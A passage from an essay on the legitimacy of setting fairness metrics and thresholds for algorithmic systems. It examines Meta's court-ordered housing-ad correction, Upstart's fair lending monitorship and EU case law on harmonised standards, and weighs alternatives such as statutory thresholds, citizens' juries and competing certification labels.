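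The researchers bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as a hair treatment, golf, university courses and insurance. They labelled only one ad in each pair as housing, which switched on the correction system. They used public voter records from North Carolina to build audiences with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it.

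The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements that the system had corrected. Those advertisements were therefore bound to be fairly close to the estimate. But the change in who saw the advertisements does not depend on that estimate. Black users received 60 to 65 per cent of the impressions of the hair advertisement without the system and about 43 to 44 per cent with it.

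Across all 36 pairs, corrected advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12 per cent more to reach each thousand. The targets did not prevent this because they covered only how impressions were divided, not how many people saw an advertisement. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which Meta shows a housing advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women then have equal shares of the impressions, even though only one woman has seen the advertisement.

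Every advertisement also counted equally towards the targets, whatever its size. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't claim it did, but they recommend a check by the reviewer and separate targets for small and large advertisements.

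Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. Ebadolahi (2025) explains in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system acts on advertisements that advertisers themselves label as housing, employment or credit. When Imana and her colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as employment or credit, Black users still received 55 to 60 per cent of its impressions, not much less than without correction. The result comes from only one advertisement, but it suggests that Meta applied the system less strictly where no court had required it.

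The Justice Department said the court's oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, and it is unclear whether Meta has met the targets since then. The department was unlikely to ask for more time, because by 2026 it had come to oppose liability for unequal effects.

### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart's lending model uses applicants' education, among other things, to predict whether they will repay a loan. The outside check of the model began with a complaint from an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center. In February 2020 the group published research suggesting that the model led to higher charges for graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges than for similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund,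 a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model. The firm published four reports, ending with *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

The monitor (the report's term for the firm and the two statistical companies that worked with it) found no evidence that any single input was standing in for race, sex or age, and no differences in interest rates large enough to investigate further. But it did find that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, and that the gap was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The monitor had often found such gaps in other lenders' models, and a gap alone doesn't break the law.

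Under American lending law, as under employment law, a company may have to replace a practice if another would serve its legitimate needs with less unequal effects. The monitor therefore looked for a less discriminatory model:

1. It compared approval rates. An impact ratio below 0.90, stricter than the four-fifths line, led to a search if the gap was also statistically significant.
2. It built alternative versions of the model by changing the settings and the combination of inputs.
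3. It rejected versions that created or worsened significant gaps for other groups, or that failed ordinary checks on a lending model.
4. It compared the accuracy of the remaining versions with that of Upstart's existing model.

The search produced a version that would have reduced the gap for Black applicants and that the monitor considered accurate enough. By then, Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended that it repeat the search on future versions instead of adopting this one. The monitor also had not checked whether the alternative would predict risk much less accurately for some groups than for others.

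Upstart accepted almost everything except the monitor's accuracy test. Suppose, for illustration, that Upstart's model has an average error of 10.0 per cent on one set of loans, and that chance alone could put its error anywhere from 9.6 to 10.4 per cent on another set. An alternative model has an error of 10.2 per cent. The monitor would accept the alternative because its error falls within that range. Upstart would instead test both models on the same loans and measure the difference directly. It might find that the alternative's error was 0.2 percentage points higher, give or take 0.05, and conclude that the alternative was worse.

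Upstart's method is better at showing whether one model is less accurate, because an unusual set of loans affects both models. But it can't show whether a loss of 0.2 points matters. The monitor's range is an imperfect attempt to answer that question. If the range reflects only chance in the sample, a lender with less data will have a wider range and must accept a larger loss of accuracy.

Upstart depends on money from other lenders and from investors, and argued that they are very sensitive to errors in its predictions. The monitor replied that some lenders already tolerate small losses in performance. A lender that rebuilds its model only when performance drops by more than 5 per cent, for example, can hardly call a smaller drop unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce discrimination. The monitor also found that the alternative model predicted defaults practically as well as Upstart's.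 The disputed loss in performance probably came mostly from worse predictions of early repayment, which costs investors interest.

If alternative models had to be equally accurate, most searches would find no acceptable one, because developers tune a model to score as well as possible on a chosen measure and nearly every alternative will score slightly worse on it. The monitor warned that a company could then run an elaborate search every year without ever changing its model, and that the testing could become "window-dressing". The monitor did not verify Upstart's claim that its own approach can substantially reduce disparities.

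The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but no court was involved, so the question was still open when the monitorship ended in March 2024. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" and its model one of the fairest available. Both claims could be true even if a fairer version of its model existed.

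### Which checks were credible

The three schemes did well on different tests of credibility.

| | New York's hiring audits | Meta's housing advertisements | Upstart's loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to measure bias | Varied widely; many auditors lacked data on race or sex | Reviewer recalculated results from Meta's totals | Monitor tested the model and built alternatives |
| Independence | Employer chose and paid the auditor | Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent | Upstart and two of its critics agreed on the monitor |
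| Answerability for errors | City could fine employers but missed most faults in the audits | Public reports, under a court's oversight | Public reports, but no regulator or court behind them |
| Mandate for value choices | Elected council required the audits and a city department chose the metric, but neither set a limit | Government lawyers negotiated the limits with Meta | Private agreement based on lending law |

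Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, had by far the best access, and Upstart deserves credit for allowing it. Guidehouse had only totals, so it could not have discovered that a fairer system was possible. But Upstart could refuse the monitor's most important recommendation with no consequence worse than some bad publicity.

A court order bound Meta, so it couldn't decide that the requirement didn't apply, as an employer in New York can. The metric and targets were fixed before the results came in, so neither Meta nor Guidehouse could switch to a more flattering measure. Guidehouse was publicly named and would have had to report any failure in a document that anyone could read. Meta's payments to Guidehouse were still a conflict of interest, but the fixed formula left a lenient reviewer little room to help Meta, mainly by accepting bad data. Test advertisements run by outsiders would be most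 useful for checking that data.

Meta met a narrow requirement. The Justice Department's complaint concerned seven characteristics, including disability, religion and family status, but the targets covered only sex and estimated race. The targets applied to housing advertisements in the United States, not to whether anyone got a home. They also took the advertiser's choice of audience as given. If a landlord advertised only in a mostly white suburb, Meta could achieve a variance of zero while showing the ad to hardly any Black users.

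A numerical limit is also relatively easy to set for housing advertisements, because nobody has to be qualified to see an advertisement for a flat. The negotiators could simply compare each group's share of impressions with its share of the eligible audience. A similar order for Marlow would have to define which applicants were suitable before anyone could calculate how many suitable women its program had rejected.

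## Who may choose among rival ideas of fairness

Whoever wrote that definition would also decide which rejected women count. Competence and independence don't entitle anyone to make that decision for other people. Even an assessor with excellent data, a flat fee from a common fund and no ties to Marlow would need someone with a mandate to choose the metric and how large a gap to tolerate.

### Three reasons to accept a rule

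Political scientists describe three sources of legitimacy, meaning reasons why people might accept a rule they didn't write. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected, or their representatives, had a say. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the process runs, for instance whether outsiders can follow it and whether someone is accountable for it. Output legitimacy depends on how well the rule works. Jerome De Cooman, a legal researcher at the University of Liège, applies all three to AI standards in *The Standardization of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

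Technical standards have drawn their legitimacy mostly from output, meaning the results they produce. Hardly anyone knows who wrote the standard for kettles, but people accept it because kettles rarely hurt them. De Cooman's example of success is telecommunications, where standards let equipment work across borders and make it cheaper to switch suppliers. His example of failure is the PIP breast implants.

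Good results can't show that a fairness standard is the right one, because people need an idea of fairness before they can say whether the results are good. They can use results to check whether a standard measures the gap it was meant to measure, but not to decide which gap matters. Suppose a standard required equal selection rates and every hiring program in Europe achieved them. Someone who cares about selection rates would call that a success, while someone who cares about false negative rates might call the same programs a failure.

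A bias standard therefore has to rest more on participation and process, and company influence weakens standards committees on both. The committees also have little experience with fundamental rights. De Cooman notes that the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation doesn't mention these rights, and that the AI Act is the first law in which the EU has tried to protect them through harmonised standards.

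### Fair procedures and fair results

In *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)* (2025), De Cooman uses a distinction between procedural and substantive fairness from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. Procedural fairness means that people can contest a decision made with AI and find out who is responsible for it. Substantive fairness means that the resulting benefits and costs fall equally and justly, and that no one suffers unfair bias or discrimination.

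If Marlow's program rejects a woman, a fair procedure might require the employer to tell her that a program scored her, name the person who can review the score, and keep the records a reviewer would need. Even if the employer did all of this, the program could keep rejecting too many suitable women.

De Cooman thinks standards can do a lot for procedural fairness by setting out how to assess risks, what to record and who answers to whom. On substantive fairness, he largely agrees with Gornet and Maxwell that standards may define measures of bias but not set how much bias is acceptable. The courts have not set a numerical threshold for committees to copy. De Cooman contrasts *Seymour-Smith*, where the Court of Justice thought a difference of 8.5 points too small, with *Villar Láiz*, a Spanish pensions case where the Court considered the difference large and he puts it at 50 per cent. Marlow's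 18-point gap lies between them.

He also finds that legislators narrowed the subject themselves. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act listed fairness among general principles in a binding article. The final Act moved it to the preamble, dropped the just distribution of benefits and costs, and concentrated on discrimination, especially discrimination caused by data. So a committee can say that lawmakers told it to look for unlawful discrimination, but not that they told it how to share out jobs or loans.

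The distinction is not sharp, because procedures also contain value choices. A standard that requires Marlow to record only precision will draw attention away from the suitable women Marlow rejects. Still, people who disagree about the right share of women at interview can often agree that a rejected applicant should be able to find out what happened.

### Cracked floors in Dublin

European judges have had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards, and their answer affects who may make the value choices in them. The leading case began with a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. Irish Asphalt supplied crushed rock for under the floors that contained pyrite, a mineral that can make rock swell. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the building became unusable. The builder, James Elliott Construction, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt.

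An Irish court found that the rock did not meet the national version of a harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a standard, since a private body had written it. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court said it could. Member states may not impose extra requirements on a product that meets a cited standard before letting it onto the market. Because products get the presumption of conformity by meeting the standard, the Court held that it "forms part of EU law". It added that the European Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, and that a standard has these legal effects only once the Commission has published a reference to it.

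The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts on how to prove a breach of contract. A bank that had bought Marlow's program under a contract promising equal error rates could likewise bring its own test results to court, whatever method the harmonised standard prescribed.

### The right to read a standard

If standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. In 2018, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the bodies that sell the standards. The Court of Justice overruled the Commission in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*. Relying on *James Elliott*, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need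 to know the rules a product must meet.

Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that the groups' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of European standardisation, while CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment did not question their copyright. The Commission has since moved towards openness. At a hearing in March 2026, its head of standards policy, Guillaume Roty, said that, under the Court's rulings, standards should be public, free and accessible (EESC, 2026).

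Access to a standard gives a rejected applicant only limited help, as a dispute over cigarettes shows. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against smoking among young people wanted filter cigarettes taken off the market. EU limits on tar and nicotine rely on ISO test methods, and a Rotterdam court had found that these take too little account of how smokers partly block the filter. The Court of Justice ruled in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* on 21 April 2026 that the foundation must have free access to the methods, at the EU's expense. But because the foundation had been able to read them, it could not rely on a different method to have the cigarettes withdrawn. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and said it left copyright protection untouched.

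A bias standard would be less binding, because the AI Act lets an authority rebut the presumption of conformity. But a woman who read the standard and found that it measured only precision would be in much the same position as the foundation. She would know which choice had gone against her but still need someone with the power to change it.

### Tracing a threshold to lawmakers

These rulings support an argument that value choices in harmonised standards must come from lawmakers. De Cooman sets out most of the steps:

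1. A harmonised standard has legal effects, so the power to write one is a delegated public power.
2. Under the *Meroni* ruling of 1958, EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use they can review. A later ruling, on the EU's securities regulator, allowed some discretion if courts can review it.
3. Choosing among fairness metrics and setting a tolerable gap involves wide discretion.
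4. Nobody can ask the Court of Justice to annul a standard, because CEN is not an EU institution. A challenge to the Commission's citation would reach only the Commission's own mistakes.

So a committee may work out how to measure a gap, but lawmakers have to decide which gap matters and how much of it to allow. The European Parliament drew a similar lesson soon after *James Elliott*, calling in July 2017 for more control and accountability over standards (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017, *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*).

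One could resist the argument by denying its first step. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads *James Elliott* as a ruling only about the Court's own jurisdiction. That reading became harder to defend once the Court used the same reasoning in a dispute about access to documents. *Is it really all about the money* traces the idea back further, to a 2012 case in which the Court treated a standard as compulsory in practice because the presumption was so strong that companies could not realistically show compliance in other ways.

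A better reply from the committees' supporters is that the Commission connects the committees to lawmakers. It writes the request, examines the drafts and refuses to cite a standard that falls short of the law. When it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 over the meaning of "risk", it was enforcing a choice legislators had made.

I find this reply convincing where lawmakers made a choice in the Act, but they didn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. Suppose the Commission receives one draft that tolerates a difference of 10 points in false negative rates and another that tolerates 20. The Act gives an official no basis for choosing between them. If the official picks one, the Commission has made the value choice instead of lawmakers. That is better than leaving the choice to a committee nobody can dismiss, because Parliament can dismiss the Commission.

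The Commission could close much of this gap by putting the metric and the tolerance in the request, since member states' representatives vote on requests before the standards bodies receive them. In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation similarly argues that standards must follow political decisions, that requests should be clearer, and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

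The issue may matter more if the Commission's October 2026 proposal to speed up standard-setting becomes law. One reason for the proposal is that the legal status of harmonised standards has become uncertain, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). The Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four and let other standards organisations contribute (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). With more organisations drafting in less time, a vague request for a standard would leave more value choices to the drafters.

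### Rival certifiers of kosher food

Certifiers have worked with contested values before. Jews who keep kosher disagree about what the rules require, and the United States has no single national standard. Food companies there hire one of several hundred private agencies, each with its own symbol. Some agencies accept beef only if the animal's lungs meet the stricter "glatt" standard, while others are more lenient, so shoppers learn which symbols they trust.

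Companies pay for kosher certification, which was once notoriously unreliable. Timothy Lytton, a law professor, cites an official estimate from 1925 that 40 per cent of the meat sold as kosher in New York was not. In *Kosher* (2013), he explains how the agencies improved. Many kosher consumers care intensely and spread news of mistakes quickly, so agencies have a reason to protect their reputations. The agencies also depend on one another. One that certifies a biscuit may rely on another's certificate for the flavouring, which gives it a reason to complain about careless work.

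New York defined kosher food by Orthodox rules until 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down the definition because the state was taking sides in a religious disagreement. The legislature then required sellers to disclose who had certified their food as kosher, and the same court upheld that law in 2012. A government that can't choose among rival ideas of fairness could similarly require every certifier to state which idea it uses, and punish false claims.

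Rival labels work for food for two reasons. The person who picks the label eats the food, or at least shares a table with those who do. And kosher rules mostly differ in strictness, so a company that meets a strict standard can usually sell to lenient customers as well. But a program that satisfies one fairness metric may have to violate another, so Marlow could not escape the dispute by aiming for the strictest label.

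### Two ways to vouch for a news site

The Journalism Trust Initiative avoids judging what journalists write, so a conservative and a socialist newspaper could both meet its standard. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, led the project, and the participants agreed the text in 2019 as a CEN workshop agreement, which needs no vote by the national standards bodies. A news outlet publishes its answers to questions about its owners, its funding, its editorial rules and how it corrects errors. An outside auditor can then check that the outlet does what it says.

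The certificate doesn't cover accuracy or balance, so a certified outlet could still publish a misleading article. Certifying the process is useful here because readers can see the article and judge it for themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 also certifies how an organisation works, but a job applicant can't see the decisions that Marlow's program made about everyone else.

NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, has its staff score news sites out of 100 on nine published criteria. Several concern process, such as disclosing owners and correcting errors, but the heaviest, worth 22 points, is whether a site repeatedly publishes false or egregiously misleading content. To score that criterion, the staff have to decide what is false. The company points out that it has scored Fox News above the left-leaning channel MSNBC, but that has not satisfied conservatives who consider its ratings slanted.

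NewsGuard ran into trouble because advertisers and technology companies used its ratings to decide which sites got money or attention. It needed no mandate to publish opinions that readers could ignore. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who would soon chair the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to large technology companies questioning their work with NewsGuard. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's documents and made two advertising groups accept limits on how they choose publishers as a condition of merging. NewsGuard says the final wording of those limits was aimed at its ratings. In February 2026 it sued the FTC, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions.

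The complaint against NewsGuard has some merit, because a news site that loses advertising over a low score never agreed to the criteria. But officials who replaced NewsGuard's judgment with their own would have even less claim to set the criteria, at least in the United States, where the government may not press companies to suppress speech on its behalf. A private rater of chatbots should expect a similar dispute once app stores or cloud companies start relying on its scores. It would be safer if it published its criteria and reasons, took no government money for its ratings, and had competitors that buyers could use instead.

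### A standard that forbids certificates

ISO 26000, published in 2010, gives guidance on social responsibility, including human rights, labour practices and the environment. Several hundred experts from about a hundred countries wrote it, in a working group with places reserved for industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations and others such as researchers. The group was about as broad as any ISO has assembled, but it could not have agreed on a test of whether a company is socially responsible.

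The text says it is not intended or appropriate for certification, and that any offer to certify against it would be a misuse. This made agreement easier, because a government that disliked a passage on labour rights, or a company that feared new costs, could accept advice more readily than a test it might fail. Still, five national members, including those of the United States and India, voted against the text.

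ISO 26000's ban on certification protected buyers from a seal that could have meant almost anything, but it didn't remove the demand for one. Standards bodies in Denmark and Austria soon wrote related documents that companies could be certified against. A bias committee that wanted to copy ISO 26000 should therefore say exactly which parts of its text a certifier may use. It could allow certificates for the test method and publish its discussion of tolerable gaps as guidance only, which would leave the choice of gap to someone else.

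### A threshold in the statute

Lawmakers could set the threshold themselves. Gornet and Maxwell object that a threshold amounts to a permitted level of discrimination, but the EU has already put one into law for pay. A 2023 directive requires larger employers to report pay gaps between women and men doing the same work or work of equal value. If the average gap in any category of workers is at least 5 per cent, and the employer neither justifies it on objective, gender-neutral grounds nor fixes it within six months, the employer must examine its pay together with the workers' representatives.

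Elected legislators chose that figure, and crossing it starts an inquiry but does not prove discrimination. A law on hiring software could work the same way. If the false negative rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points, Marlow would have to justify the difference or reduce it. An assessor could certify the measurement, and a court could decide whether the justification was adequate.

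This is the clearest mandate available, though it has drawbacks. Every employer records pay, but false negative rates are much harder to obtain. Legislators would also need different metrics for hiring, credit and medicine, and might take years to correct a bad one. They could reduce that problem by setting the metric in the statute and letting a public authority adjust the tolerance, subject to a parliamentary veto.

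A deeper objection is that anti-discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from majorities, so a majority vote is an odd way to decide how many mistakes a minority must put up with. I think this is a reason to let courts strike down a discriminatory threshold, but not to give the choice to a committee, where the same minority may have no seat.

### What two citizens' juries chose

A panel of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, could advise the legislators. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report a trial of this in Britain. Two 18-person juries spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the trade-off between an AI system's accuracy and its ability to explain its decisions. They compared three systems, with the more accurate ones explaining less, in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and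 dealing with offenders.

The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in the two medical situations, but in hiring and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. Some wanted explanations because they can help people notice bias or show a rejected applicant what to improve. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, drew on their work for its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

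The juries handled a different choice that was about as difficult as choosing a fairness metric, and their answers depended on the use. That supports separate thresholds for hiring and medicine. It also suggests that a regulator can get a more considered answer from the public than it would get from an election.

Small panels are an unreliable basis for setting a number. If the public were evenly divided on a question, a jury of 18 would still split by two to one or more about a quarter of the time by chance. A group that makes up 4 per cent of the population would have, on average, less than one member on each jury. Whoever writes the options also has considerable power, since jurors who see three systems can't vote for a fourth. Voters can't remove a panel, just as they can't remove a standards committee, so its advice gets a mandate only when lawmakers adopt it, preferably after explaining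 in public which parts they rejected.

In a larger exercise in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, many of them written by participants. Anthropic then trained a model on the statements that won support across opinion groups. The groups disagreed about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first, so statements on either side were excluded. Selecting for agreement worked well for much of a chatbot's behaviour, but it left out the questions on which people most want to know a chatbot's slant.

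### Several labels at once

The remaining option is to let several certificates coexist, each stating its own idea of fairness. Nobody then needs a mandate to choose for everyone. For hiring software, four labels might give these results for Marlow's original program:

| What the label promises | Requirement | Marlow's result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar chances of getting through | Impact ratio of at least 0.80 | Fails, at 0.70 |
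| Suitable people have similar chances | False negative rates within 10 points | Fails, at 10% and 30% |
| Unsuitable people have similar chances | False positive rates within 10 points | Fails, at 30% and 14% |
| A pass means the same for everyone | Precision within 10 points | Passes, at 75% and 83% |

Marlow would buy the fourth label and never mention the others. Its certificate would be accurate, and employers would probably be content with it. But the women harmed by that choice can't choose which program an employer uses, and most of them won't know which label it had. Credit works the same way, since a bank picks the scoring system and the borrower has to live with the score. In both cases someone must set a minimum that the buyer can't opt out of, and private labels can only add to it.

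Chatbots that people choose for themselves are different, because each user can look for a label that fits their own idea of fairness. One user might want balance between the main American parties, another might want a chatbot that declines to give political opinions, and a religious user might prefer one that openly argues from a particular tradition. If the label is misleading, the person who chose it gets the slanted answers and can stop using the chatbot. Users can also check a label by making the same request from both sides. Because private certifiers would issue these labels, an American government wouldn't have to decide which political views count as neutral.

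The labels would need to be specific enough for someone else to test, such as "gives equally developed arguments for the positions of both main American parties." A buyer would learn nothing from "politically fair." Governments could prosecute false claims without approving the ideas behind them, as New York now does with kosher food.

Free choice has limits here too. Many people use whichever chatbot came with their phone, and pupils use the one their school bought. People might also reasonably worry if each side picked a chatbot that agreed with it, though readers have long chosen newspapers that way. These are reasons for schools and public bodies to explain their choice of label, but I don't think they justify a single official definition of neutrality.

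Who may choose an idea of fairness depends on how someone uses a system, not what kind of system it is. For example, a landlord could ask a chatbot to rank prospective tenants. The landlord may have picked that chatbot for its politics, but the tenants didn't pick it, and they should get whatever minimum protection the law sets for housing decisions.
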